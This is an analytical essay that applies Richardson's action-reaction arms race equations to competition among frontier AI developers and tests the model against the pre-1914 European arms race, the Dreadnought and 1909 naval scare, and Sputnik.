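# Action-reaction arms race models and AI releases

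## Richardson's equations and what they would mean for AI releases

An arms race is a lasting rivalry in which two hostile powers compete to build up their forces. The phrase dates from the nineteenth century, and after 1918 many people saw an arms race as one cause of the First World War. The best-known explanation of how a race keeps going is the action-reaction model, in which each side's effort responds to the other's. For example, one government orders battleships, its neighbour orders battleships in response, and the first government concludes that it ordered too few.

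People now describe AI companies in much the same way. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, a company that announces a breakthrough pressures its competitors to respond quickly with their own releases, and the competitors often cut short their planned safety evaluations.

Whether a release makes rivals speed up matters a great deal to a developer that would rather not speed AI up. Suppose a company has finished a model stronger than anything on the market, but thinks that safety research needs more time. If its rivals would have moved at the same pace anyway, releasing the model doesn't reduce the time available for that research. If the release makes them start their next training run early, it does. A developer that slows down also can't be sure how its rivals will respond. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing",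 which means deliberately slowing work on AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. An obvious obstacle, which Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, is that no company wants to hold back while it expects its competitors to carry on at full speed.

Both worries turn on how strongly one developer's effort responds to another's. A physicist gave that quantity a letter more than a century ago.

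### The two equations

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) was an English Quaker who made his name in the mathematics of weather. While he served with an ambulance unit during the First World War he began to write the causes of war as equations, and he published a first version in 1919. Few people noticed until 1960, when his book *Arms and Insecurity* came out after his death. Since then, as Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, puts it, the equations have done for students of arms races roughly what supply and demand curves do for economists. They are:

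dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the levels of arms of two countries, X and Y, and dx/dt is the rate at which X's level is changing. The term ky is X's reaction to Y. The more arms Y has, the faster X arms, and the reaction coefficient k sets how much faster. If time is measured in years and k is 0.5, each unit of arms Y has adds half a unit a year to X's rate of arming. The term −ax slows X's arming as X's own level rises, because arms cost money and people grumble about the cost, and a is called the fatigue coefficient. The grievance term, g, covers every push to arm that does not depend on the rival's level. It can be negative if a country is content with things as they are. The second equation describes Y in the same way, with l, b and h in place of k, a and g.

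Under Richardson's equations, if both countries scrap all their arms, x and y are zero but dx/dt equals g, so a country with a grievance starts rearming at once. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, quotes Richardson on this point: "Mutual disarmament without satisfaction is not permanent".

The levels stop changing when both rates are zero. Then ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. Each of these is a straight line, and the lines cross at one point (unless ab equals kl, in which case they run parallel). Substituting one into the other gives the balance point:

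x₀ = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y₀ = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl)

Do the two countries actually go there? Let u and v be the distances of x and y from the balance point. The grievance terms cancel, leaving du/dt = kv − au and dv/dt = lu − bv, and eliminating v gives a single equation for u:

d²u/dt² + (a + b) du/dt + (ab − kl) u = 0

Its solutions are combinations of terms of the form e^(λt), where λ solves λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. Both roots are real, and they have a negative sum, −(a + b), and a product of ab − kl. If ab is greater than kl, both roots are negative, so any disturbance dies away and the race is stable. If ab is less than kl, one root is positive, so the distance from balance grows exponentially and the race is unstable.

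The condition is easier to remember as a series of reactions. If Y adds one unit of arms, X eventually adds k/a units in response, and Y then adds l/b times X's increase. Each round therefore multiplies the previous increase by kl/(ab). If that factor is below one, the increases shrink toward zero.

Grievances shift the balance point but do not appear in the stability condition. Two countries with no aggressive intent can therefore still escalate without limit if they react strongly enough to each other and start from a high enough level. This is why Richardson suspected that much of what people condemn as aggressive intention is "really only defensiveness", a matter of the reaction coefficients k and l rather than the grievances g and h.

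### An example, and then a mistake

If k = l = 0.5, a = b = 1 and g = h = 10, then kl (0.25) is less than ab (1), so the race is stable and both sides settle at 15/0.75 = 20. Each side would have settled at 10 with no rival to react to, so half of each arsenal is a reaction to the other.

If X's intelligence service overestimates Y's level by a constant 8, X responds to Y's perceived capability rather than its actual capability, and X's equation becomes dx/dt = k(y + 8) − ax + g. Since k times 8 is 4, the error has the same effect as raising X's grievance term from 10 to 14. X then settles at 19/0.75, about 25.3, and Y at 17/0.75, about 22.7.

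Y made no mistake in responding, because X really had armed. But the response raised Y's real level 2.7 above what it would otherwise have been, which made a third of X's error true. If X's analysts ever get a good look at Y, they will find that it did have more than 20.

How much of an error comes true depends on the reactions. The share is kl/(ab − kl). It is one third in the example, and it reaches the whole of the error when kl is half of ab. Closer to the edge of stability there is no ceiling: a small misjudgement can call up a real buildup several times its own size. (All this concerns an error that persists. A one-time jump in one side's level fades in a stable race.)

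An outsider who measures the true levels of both countries but doesn't know what X believed will see X behaving as though its grievance were 14. Hostility and bad intelligence produce the same figures, so telling them apart requires some record of what X's leaders thought at the time. The same kind of record is needed for a company that hears a rumour about a competitor's unreleased model.

### The security dilemma, and stopping to think

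International relations scholars use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which defensive arming makes nobody safer. A state that feels exposed buys weapons to protect itself. Its neighbour can see the weapons but cannot verify their purpose, so it buys some too. The first state then faces a better-armed neighbour than before, even though neither wanted a war. Richardson (1951) made the same point in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, a short article in *Nature*, where he wrote that governments mean their peacetime arms to overawe possible enemies, but the arms provoke those enemies to prepare their defence.

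Some writers expect the same between states that compete over AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the mere possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI far beyond human ability arrives very quickly, could set off an intense security dilemma. It cites a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI. The defence analyst Paul Scharre is more sceptical, at least about military competition and the word "race". As *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) summarises his case, AI is a general-purpose technology and harder to count than warships, military spending on it grows far more slowly than spending did in real arms races, and the competition looks more like an ordinary security dilemma. The same work distinguishes reciprocal competition from parallel modernisation,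 where two sides upgrade at the same time for their own reasons. The distinction also matters for companies, because cheaper computing helps every AI developer move faster at once, which can look exactly as if they were reacting to each other.

Richardson wrote that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and in *Nature* he said that treating nations as deterministic was a caricature.

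Fudenberg and Koh work out what happens when two AI firms do stop to think, but care only about profit. Each firm chooses a speed of development between zero and one at each moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and institutions, rises at its own fixed rate. Once the more capable firm's AI is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk does not shrink as the AI gets further above the threshold. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, pacing (holding back) is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, so two firms with identical costs and risks may race or hold back depending on what each expects of the other.

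This makes k hard to measure. In that middle range there is no fixed coefficient, because the response depends on expectations, and a public promise or a broken one could change it overnight. Under the model's pacing strategy, the firm that is behind always runs at full speed until it catches up, while the leader pauses at a chosen distance above the threshold. A lagging firm running at full speed is therefore poor evidence that restraint has failed.

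### Reacting late

Richardson's countries react instantly. Real ones need time to find out what the rival has done, to argue about it and then to build something, and mathematicians have added a time lag to the equations since at least 1978, when W. W. Hill published a version. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, have now corrected Hill's result. In the simplest of their models, both the reaction term and the fatigue term depend on the levels of some time τ ago. The balance point is then stable only if ab is greater than kl and the lag is also shorter than

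π [(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] / [4(ab − kl)]

Hill's threshold was three times too long. For the numbers in the example, the formula gives π/3, or about 1.05 units of time. If the coefficients are per year, two countries that would otherwise settle at 20 no longer do so once the lag exceeds about twelve and a half months. For countries that both react and tire four times as fast, the limit is about three months.

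Past the threshold, the levels start to swing. In the example, where the two sides are alike, the first swing to grow is in the difference between them, with X ahead, then Y, and a full cycle lasting about four times the lag. This resembles the way AI developers take turns at the top of benchmark tables, but the resemblance is weak evidence for the model because two firms with staggered release schedules would also alternate without reacting to each other.

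Faria and Martynyuk conclude that slow decisions alone can destroy a peace both sides want. This conclusion depends on their assumption that a country responds late to its own level as well as to its rival's. If each side responded to its own level at once and lagged only in responding to its rival's, ab > kl would be enough for stability however long the lag. An AI company knows today what it is spending today, but it cannot easily stop a half-built data centre, so its response to its own level is probably partly immediate and partly delayed.

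### Putting AI developers into the equations

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models an AI arms race between attackers and defenders of financial systems, whose capabilities evolve together. Its numbers are illustrative. A version for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, would look something like this.

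| Term | Between states | Between AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | warships, warheads, defence budgets | spending, capability of the best model, months gained on a release date, weeks of testing |
| k and l | response to the other side's forces | response to a rival's release, announcement or rumoured model |
| a and b | cost and public weariness | cost of computing, shortages of chips, power and staff |
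| g and h | old quarrels, ambitions | plans, investors' demands and technical progress that would push a developer on with no rival in sight |
| time lag | intelligence, debate, factory building | noticing, deciding, training, testing |

The model's results depend mostly on the choice of x. Money is the easiest thing to count, but it is an input, and Smith notes that countries differ in how much capability they get for a given military budget. AI companies surely do too. It is also hard to tell how much of the spending is due to rivalry. The four largest US cloud providers planned about $325 billion of capital expenditure for 2025, according to figures in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), and most of that money buys data centres and chips, which also serve other customers.

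If x is instead the capability of a developer's best model, the pace of training is dx/dt, on the left-hand side. A release date is a single event and has no level, so one has to convert it into a quantity such as the number of weeks by which a company beat its own plan. For weeks of testing, k has the opposite sign, because testing time falls when the rival's level rises. The equations allow all of this, and x and y can be different sorts of things, as in Smith's example of a lopsided race between castle design and siege trains.

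A developer may react to how far ahead its rival is rather than to how good it is. Richardson tried this form of reaction in his arms model, replacing ky with K(y − x), and found that the race is then always stable. With K at 0.5 and the other numbers as before, both sides settle at 10, the level each would reach alone. He rejected this version as inadequate because arms races do occur.

The idea that each side responds to the gap between them may deserve reconsideration for AI. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a laboratory game chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded both to their opponent's earlier choices and to their own position in the race, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This pattern resembles a response to the gap, although the participants were people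 in a game, not a company with a board and a safety team.

Suppose each developer also wants to be ahead by some margin m, although they cannot both be ahead. The model then settles at (g + Km)/a. For a margin of 10 that is 15, which is higher than before but still finite. The level stays finite because of the fatigue coefficient, a, and fatigue is where AI seems to differ most from battleships.

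### Where the fit is poor

Unlike a battleship, which costs money every year and earns none, a frontier model brings in revenue that pays for the next one. This lowers the coefficient a and could make it negative. If a is zero in the version with a margin, both levels rise forever at a steady rate. If a is negative in Richardson's original version, a company's level grows exponentially even when k is zero and it ignores its rivals. (The test ab > kl assumes that a and b are positive, and gives the wrong answer when both are negative.) Exponential growth in AI spending is therefore not evidence of a race. Smith makes the same objection about military budgets, which can grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country or because a third country worries both. He also reports an argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that increasing returns to scale would invalidate the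 Richardson approach altogether, since a system may then have several balance points and the outcome depends on where it starts.

Companies also have a financial motive to react, because the faster their rivals improve, the faster their existing models lose revenue. Zhang and colleagues followed every model version on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch from one company's model to another's by changing one line of text. They defined a frontier version as one in the top tenth for capability when it was released. A frontier version's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of the launch period and fell by 96 percent in the first year. Newer versions from rival firms took about four fifths of the lost share.

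That is a strong incentive, but two things weaken it. The market was growing so fast that the median frontier version still on sale a year later earned about as much money as before. OpenRouter's buyers are also the ones who can leave most easily, and its data exclude large firms with negotiated contracts and the developers' own consumer apps. The study also measures only how a rival's release affects revenue, not how the losing company responds.

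Stability also depends on the number of players. Suppose several identical developers have the coefficients from the example, and each reacts to the sum of all the others' levels. Two developers are stable. With three, the reactions exactly cancel the fatigue and the levels rise slowly without limit. With four, they grow exponentially. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI already make four, without counting the Chinese companies. Smith notes the general result that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair of them is stable. But developers may not react to the sum. If each reacts only to its strongest rival, it has one opponent however many companies there are, and the example stays stable.

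Economic models of the industry suggest that the number of firms matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

Richardson's account of fear does not cover copying. Competitors learn from a new model that something is possible, and sometimes roughly how to do it. They can also study the model's answers or train on them. Y's progress then raises x by making X's work easier, even if nobody at X feels threatened. In the equations this effect would be part of k, and it matters as much as fear does to a developer worried about speeding up the field, though copying and fear are different explanations of why rivals moved.

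Secrecy may be the worst of these problems. Developers have models in-house that the public has not seen, so a rival reacts to what they have released plus a guess about the rest. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay during which a firm's newest capabilities stay hidden, and find that pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before the other can respond. Secrecy can also produce errors like the overestimate of 8 in the example. If X underestimated its rival instead, it would slow down for no good reason.

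The military record is discouraging for anyone hoping to estimate k for AI companies from data. Researchers have had decades of annual budgets for pairs of states that plainly regarded each other as enemies, yet Smith concludes that there is limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 looked like a good case, but the relationship seemed to break down around the time both went nuclear. Results also change with the measure of spending, the exchange rate and the other variables in the equation, so a researcher can keep searching until something confirms what he or she already believed. A handful of AI releases since 2022, from several firms that keep their plans secret, will not give a more reliable estimate. The equations are still useful for working out what to ask, but the answers have to come from what particular companies knew, planned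 and changed.

### What a developer might do in reply

Saying that Google or OpenAI "reacted" can mean several things, some of which speed up AI much more than others. Any of these reactions counts as escalation only if the company went beyond what it had already planned.

The quickest reply to a rival is to release an existing model earlier than planned. This can happen within days. It adds nothing to what the company can do, but customers get the model sooner, as do competitors who want to learn from it. Observers can easily mistake a coincidence for this kind of reply. Zhang and colleagues found that comparable rival models arrive on OpenRouter almost continuously, so nearly every launch comes shortly after somebody else's. Two close launch dates are therefore weak evidence that a company moved its release forward, and a document showing a later planned date would be much stronger evidence.

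A company can also react to a rival's model by starting a training run it had not planned, making a run bigger, or dropping another project to free the chips. This is a bigger commitment, since frontier runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars and the result appears only after training and testing. This kind of reaction does raise capability. Because of the delay, a large model that appears two weeks after a rival's cannot have been trained in response to it.

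Increased spending takes even longer to have an effect, and its effect lasts longest. Companies write off the chips in their data centres over five or six years, so a spending decision made out of fear keeps adding capacity long after the fear has passed, even once everyone knows the rival's model was weaker than it looked. Spending is also the hardest reaction to identify, because cheap capital or growing demand would raise all the companies' budgets together.

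Reducing testing saves time but doesn't improve the model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes how one company cuts its safety work and gains on the others, who then cut theirs to keep up, leaving all of them with less safety than they wanted and in much the same relative positions. Reduced testing often accompanies an earlier release, but a company can also release earlier by dropping a feature or assigning more people to testing. To show that a rival's launch led a company to cut safety work, one would need to know how long the company had planned to test and how long it did.

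## Europe before 1914: the Dreadnought and Richardson's own test

Richardson tried his equations on the arms race that preceded the First World War, with what looks at first sight like extraordinary success. He presented the result to the British Association in Cambridge in 1938 and published it in *Nature* that October.

Richardson used the defence budgets of two alliances, France with Russia and Germany with Austria-Hungary, and left Britain out. The figures below, in millions of pounds, come from the country budgets in *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*.

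| Year | France and Russia | Germany and Austria-Hungary | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 115.3 | 83.9 | 199.2 | 31.4 |
| 1910 | 119.4 | 85.4 | 204.8 | 34.0 |
| 1911 | 127.8 | 87.1 | 214.9 | 40.7 |
| 1912 | 145.0 | 93.7 | 238.7 | 51.3 |
| 1913 | 166.7 | 122.3 | 289.0 | 44.4 |

To turn two equations into one graph, Richardson had to simplify. The alliances were of similar size, so he assumed that they had the same reaction coefficient (k = l) and the same fatigue coefficient (a = b). He also changed the meaning of x and y. Richardson (1938), in *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, redefined x as "threats minus co-operation", so that a defence budget counts only so far as it exceeds an allowance for trade and other friendly dealings. He treated that allowance as constant. Adding the two equations then gives

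dT/dt = (k − a)(T − T₀)

where T is the combined budget of all four countries and T₀ is a constant that depends on the allowances, the grievances and k − a. If the model holds, a plot of the yearly increase against the total should be a straight line with a slope of k − a.

Five budgets give four yearly increases of £5.6, £10.1, £23.8 and £50.3 million. Richardson plotted each increase against the average of the totals before and after it, and all four points fall within £1 million of a straight line. The line has a slope of about 0.73 a year and reaches zero growth at a total of about £195 million (Richardson made it £194 million). Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) reprints a passage in which he said he was "incredulous about the marvelously good fit". He concluded that foreign politics in those years had "a rather machine-like quality".

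A positive slope means that k is larger than a, so the race was unstable. The amount by which spending exceeded T₀ doubled in a little under a year. Richardson dated the start of the race to 1909, when the four countries spent £199 million, just over T₀.

The line has some strange implications. It implies that if the four governments had spent 3 percent less in 1909, they would have been just below the threshold and would have disarmed completely within a decade. It also implies that if peace had lasted until 1918, they would have been spending about £3.8 billion a year, thirteen times as much as in 1913.

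### Why so close a fit proves little

Four points are very few for fitting both a slope and a crossing point. Neighbouring points also share a budget, so they are not independent. The main problem, though, is that adding the two alliances together hides any reaction between them, and more data would not fix this. The slope gives only k − a, not the two values separately. As Smith's objection about exponential growth implies, the line would look the same if k were zero and domestic pressures had made a equal to −0.73.

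Subtracting the equations instead of adding them is more revealing. On Richardson's own assumptions, the gap D between the two alliances' budgets follows

dD/dt = −(k + a)(D − D₀)

where D₀ is another constant. Since he took k and a to be positive, the gap should approach a fixed value in smaller and smaller steps, however fast the total is growing. In fact it widened by 2.6, then 6.7, then 10.6, and then narrowed by 6.9. Richardson could have escaped this by giving the alliances different coefficients, but he would have lost the derivation of his straight line along with it.

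The spending of individual countries looks even less mechanical. Germany spent slightly less in 1911 than in 1909, then raised its budget by 40 percent in 1913 alone. To explain that increase, a historian would want to know what happened in Berlin in 1912, which the graph doesn't show.

### One ship

The naval race between Britain and Germany is a different kind of test because many people say that a single move started it. Britain had also announced how it would react. Since 1889 it had followed the "two-power standard", under which its navy should be at least as strong as the next two largest combined. Smith gives this as a historical example of a reaction function.

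In February 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS *Dreadnought*. According to 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016), a typical battleship at the turn of the century had piston engines, four 12-inch guns and some smaller ones. *Dreadnought* had turbines and a main battery of only heavy guns. Portsmouth dockyard built her in little more than a year, instead of the usual two. Every older battleship now looked obsolete, and Britain owned more of those than anyone else. Critics have since blamed Admiral Sir John Fisher, the navy's professional head, for erasing Britain's lead and letting Germany compete on almost equal terms.

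Richardson's equations have no term for a single new weapon that makes a country's existing arms and its rival's lose most of their value. In his model, stocks of arms only build up or run down.

The main objection to the idea that *Dreadnought* started the race is that Germany was already building a fleet aimed at Britain, and Britain was already alarmed by it, years before Britain laid the ship's keel. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz took over the German naval office in 1897 with a plan for a fleet so strong that Britain could not destroy it without exposing itself to France and Russia. The German parliament passed his first navy law in 1898 and a second in 1900, which roughly doubled the planned fleet. Britain hardly noticed the first law, but by 1902 Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, was telling the cabinet that Germany was building with a war against Britain in mind.

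Other navies were moving towards the same kind of ship. In 1903 the Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti published a plan for a battleship with twelve 12-inch guns, and Homer Poundstone, an American naval officer, proposed one with twelve 11-inch guns. According to The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship*, Japan laid down the *Satsuma* in 1905 and planned to give her twelve 12-inch guns, but it ran short of barrels and used 10-inch guns in place of most of them. The United States laid down the *South Carolina*, with eight heavy guns, in December 1906. If Fisher had done nothing, another navy would probably have had an all-big-gun battleship within a few years.

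Ross argues in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* that Fisher did not much care for battleships. In 1904 Fisher wrote that torpedoes and submarines had made the traditional battleship useless. He was under pressure to save money, and he hoped to protect Britain with submarines and its trade with fast, heavily gunned cruisers, later known as battlecruisers. The naval budget for 1905–06 provided for four of these cruisers (the government later dropped one) and only one battleship, the *Dreadnought*. Ross thinks Fisher pushed the battleship through first because it would prove the turbines and guns to doubters, because the public would not give up battleships overnight, and because he could hurry the work at Portsmouth, a yard he had once run. The plan went wrong when the *Dreadnought* became the standard that everybody copied. She was at sea about two years before the first battlecruiser, and Fisher's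 own committee recommended building more ships like her.

Ross adds that Fisher may have hoped that building so quickly would stun rivals into hesitating. In Richardson's terms, he would have been betting that a rival's reaction coefficient was negative, but Germany increased its spending instead. Early in 1905 the German naval attaché in London correctly reported that Britain was planning a new class of battleship. Tirpitz reacted to this report, and by the autumn he had decided to match the plan. His bill raised spending by about a third over the 1900 law, to pay for two dreadnoughts (as people soon called all ships of the type) and a large cruiser each year. The Reichstag passed it in May 1906, some months before *Dreadnought* had finished her trials.

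The German bill met strong opposition over its cost until a diplomatic crisis over Morocco stirred up German feeling against Britain and France. Without that crisis, Germany might have responded to the Dreadnought with a smaller programme.

### Did she cause the race, hasten it or reshape it?

Whether *Dreadnought* fits Richardson's model depends partly on why Britain built it, and historians disagree about that. Arthur Marder, whose books dominated the subject from the 1960s, saw Fisher's reforms as a response to Germany, which would make the ship one more step in a race already under way. Among later historians, Jon Sumida stressed Britain's shortage of money, Charles Fairbanks pointed to the savings from using fewer types of gun and to French cruisers designed to raid British trade, and Nicholas Lambert emphasised submarines and the defence of a worldwide empire. If these later historians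 are right, Britain took the step that most provoked Germany for reasons that had little to do with Germany. In Richardson's terms, Germany (Y) would still see Britain's arms (x) increase, but Britain's reaction to German arms (k) would not be the cause.

In *Dreadnought*, John Brooks (2007) makes the best case that the ship hastened the race. He points out that Britain had previously let other navies innovate and then responded, which it could do because its yards built faster than anyone's. Brooks argues that one more generation of improved battleships of the older type would have kept Britain just as safe and delayed the next round of building. Ross replies that Fisher's battlecruisers, already on order, would have made such ships look slow and undergunned before they were finished.

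Ross's reply is a good defence of Fisher's decision, but it does not show that the decision had no effect on the timing. Tirpitz decided on his new programme after hearing about a British ship, and he might have taken longer to respond to a Japanese or American one. A delay of a year or two seems plausible. The dates do rule out the claim that *Dreadnought* caused the rivalry. 1914-1918-online describes both a new race beginning in 1906 and a ship that "changed the nature" of an existing one, and the second description is better.

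### The scare of 1909

In 1908 Germany raised its building rate again, from three large ships a year to four, while Britain ordered only two dreadnoughts. That autumn British officials began to hear that Germany was secretly building ships faster than even its new timetable called for.

Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* traces what the British knew. In October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that shipyards had already received orders for two battleships that were not due to be ordered until the following April. The British naval attaché, Captain Herbert Heath, confirmed this and added that the yards were collecting materials. Early in 1909 Trevor Dawson, an arms company director who gathered intelligence for the navy, went to see the Schichau yard in Danzig. The yard refused to let him in, so he walked out onto the frozen water in front of it and saw work under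 way on the keel of a large battleship. Dawson also reported that Krupp, which made Germany's heavy guns, was buying about as much nickel for six months as all the main British arms firms together used in a year.

The Admiralty, which ran the navy, had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. It now forecast 17 and thought 21 possible, while Britain would have 18. According to The Spectator (1909), the Conservative leader, Arthur Balfour, calculated in Parliament that Germany could be ahead by 13 to 10 as early as December 1910. Crowds took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". The Liberal government, which had come to office promising to cut spending, provided for four dreadnoughts at once and four more if they proved necessary, and eventually built all eight.

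Germany had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912.

The intelligence reports were largely true. In March 1909 Tirpitz admitted to the Reichstag that he had promised the contracts for two ships, the future *Oldenburg* and *Goeben*, months early. He explained that he had wanted a better price and that Schichau had started work to avoid laying men off. The British wrongly assumed that ships begun early would be finished early. They also counted too many of these ships. According to a letter in The Spectator, the case made by Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy, rested on four ships ordered ahead of time.

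The Admiralty's director of intelligence thought Germany could finish a battleship in little more than two years, but German yards needed 36 to 40 months. British visitors had reported accurately on the enormous new workshops, but they had not seen the German navy's constant design changes and late inspections, or the slow deliveries from the combine that made nearly all its armour. The old forecast of 13 ships was already three too high before the reports of secret contracts, and the supposed acceleration added another four to it.

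A harmless explanation had been available from the start. Seligmann finds that the previous attaché, Philip Dumas, very probably told Fisher in August 1908 that the Germans were starting ships early to keep their yards busy during a slump. Ten days later, Fisher told McKenna almost exactly that. The German government also gave assurances. A question printed in Hansard (1909), the official record of Parliament, refers to its declaration that it would not speed up its programme or have 13 dreadnoughts before the end of 1912. This was far closer to the truth than the Admiralty's forecast. But Tirpitz had been caught doing something he had always denied, and officials in London no longer trusted his other statements. Fisher wrote that Britain needed "a large margin against lying". Hansard (1910) printed the official German completion date for the two disputed ships a year later. It was 8 April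 1912, three years after the normal contract date, as Tirpitz had said.

Some historians suspect that the Admiralty exaggerated the danger to get money, and David Lloyd George, the finance minister, dismissed the reports at the time as contractors' gossip. Seligmann's evidence is against this, at least for most of those involved. McKenna had been appointed to restrain naval spending and risked his career by reversing himself. One admiral gave the forecasts of 17 and 21 in a private letter to a colleague whom he had no reason to mislead. In 1913 the navy's internal handbooks still repeated the story of the early contracts. Britain therefore reacted to a perceived capability that its leaders sincerely believed was real.

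It is harder to say how many of the eight ships were due to the mistake. The Admiralty had wanted at least six by December 1908, partly because of the German law passed that March, and Fisher swore that he would not accept four. Without the reports from Danzig, the cabinet might well have held him to four or settled on six. That puts the escalation at between two and four battleships. Its causes included a German law, a slump in shipbuilding, an unreliable assurance and a bad estimate of building times. Tirpitz's early contracts triggered the scare, but they would have caused little trouble if the Admiralty had known how slowly German armour plate arrived.

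### What happened to the race

In an unstable race, eight extra British ships should have prompted an even larger German buildup. But Germany passed no new navy law until 1912, and the new chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted better relations with Britain. When the British war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912, the two sides failed to agree because Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in a future war, and Britain saw little reason to make concessions for a naval superiority it already had. The race slowed anyway. When war came in 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, and Germany had fewer than 21.

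This makes it hard to treat Richardson's 0.73 as a fact about the whole period. The naval race may have been stable all along. A new type of ship and then a false alarm would have raised the level towards which both sides were building, and they would have built rapidly from 1906 to 1909 to reach it. A few years of steep growth look much the same whether a stable race is adjusting or an unstable one has just begun.

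The coefficients may instead have changed, and the German evidence for this is stronger. Germany's national debt doubled between 1900 and 1908, and the Reichstag resisted new taxes. Russia was also enlarging its army, so from 1912 Germany put land forces first. Germany's naval fatigue coefficient therefore depended on Russia's army buildup, which a model of two navies leaves out.

It also explains how the naval race could fade while Richardson's line kept climbing. His budgets combine armies and navies, and most of the growth in European military spending before the war went to armies. Germany's total military budget jumped by 40 percent in one year, just after it had begun to give up the naval contest with Britain.

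## Sputnik, 1957

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It was a polished metal sphere, 58 centimetres across, that did little except send out radio beeps. Within a year the United States had a civilian space agency, a new military research agency and a federal programme for science education. "Sputnik moment" is now a stock phrase for a rival's achievement that spurs a country to act, and in 2025 people used it to describe the release of an AI model.

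When Sputnik launched in October 1957, the White House had expected a Soviet satellite for almost two years, and the Soviet rocket had already flown in August. Everyone else found out in October, so Sputnik is a less simple case of one side moving and the other responding than it looks.

### The rocket and its warhead

Sputnik was launched on an R-7 rocket, which the Soviet government had ordered in 1954 as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could carry a hydrogen bomb to the United States. The first three R-7s failed between May and July 1957. One exploded 104 seconds into flight, one failed to lift off in three days of attempts, and one flew for 33 seconds. On 21 August the fourth flew 6,500 kilometres to Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

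On 27 August *Pravda* printed TASS's *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957) on page 2. TASS claimed that missiles could now reach any part of the world. According to Siddiqi's *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year*, the American press paid little attention, and most of those who noticed dismissed the claim.

They were partly right. Siddiqi explains in The Space Review's *Sputnik remembered* that the container for the dummy warhead disintegrated about 10 kilometres above the target. The same thing happened on the next flight, on 7 September. The Soviet Union had an intercontinental rocket but no warhead container that could survive the descent, and its engineers needed weeks or months to find out why. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, suggested launching a satellite in the meantime, which would test everything on the rocket except the container. The military agreed,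 so the timing of Sputnik's launch was partly a result of the warhead problem.

Sputnik weighed 83.6 kilograms, which astonished American scientists, who were planning something far lighter. But the size of the R-7, the rocket that launched it, was partly a sign of Soviet backwardness. Harford's *Korolev's Triple Play* (1997) explains that the R-7 was so powerful because its designers did not know how heavy the Soviet bomb would be and planned for a very heavy one. American engineers could build smaller warheads because they had better electronics, according to Erik Conway, a NASA historian quoted in Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* (2007).

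### Korolev's race

Each side had been misreading the other's satellite plans since 1955. That year American newspapers and the CIA took an article in the Soviet press as evidence that the Soviet Union was racing to launch a satellite. Siddiqi (2017) points out in the first part of *Sputnik remembered* that there was no such plan. But the worry was one reason, though not the main one, why the White House announced on 29 July 1955 that the United States would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme due to run from July 1957 to December 1958.

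Korolev had been asking for a satellite programme since 1954, without much success. The American announcement gave him an argument and a deadline. A month later he told Soviet scientists that he hoped to start launching between April and July 1957, just before the Geophysical Year began. He first planned a satellite laboratory weighing a tonne or more, but it soon fell behind schedule.

In September 1956 the US Army fired a Jupiter-C rocket from Florida that travelled 3,350 miles and reached a height of 682 miles. Korolev wrongly believed that the flight was a failed attempt to launch a satellite. He told his government so in January 1957 and asked permission to launch something much simpler than the laboratory. He was still worried in the last days before Sputnik's launch. An American was due to give a paper called "Satellite Over the Planet" at a conference in Washington, and Korolev took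 the title to mean that an American launch was coming. The KGB told him it had no sign of one, but he brought Sputnik forward by two days.

So Korolev was racing a programme that was not competing with him. He was right about American capability, though. The Jupiter-C could have launched a satellite, and before the flight Wernher von Braun, who ran the Army's rocket work, had been warned not to put one in the nose cone. According to *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of *Eisenhower for Our Time*, the deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, told President Eisenhower on 8 October 1957 that the Army's Redstone rocket could have orbited a satellite "a year or more ago".

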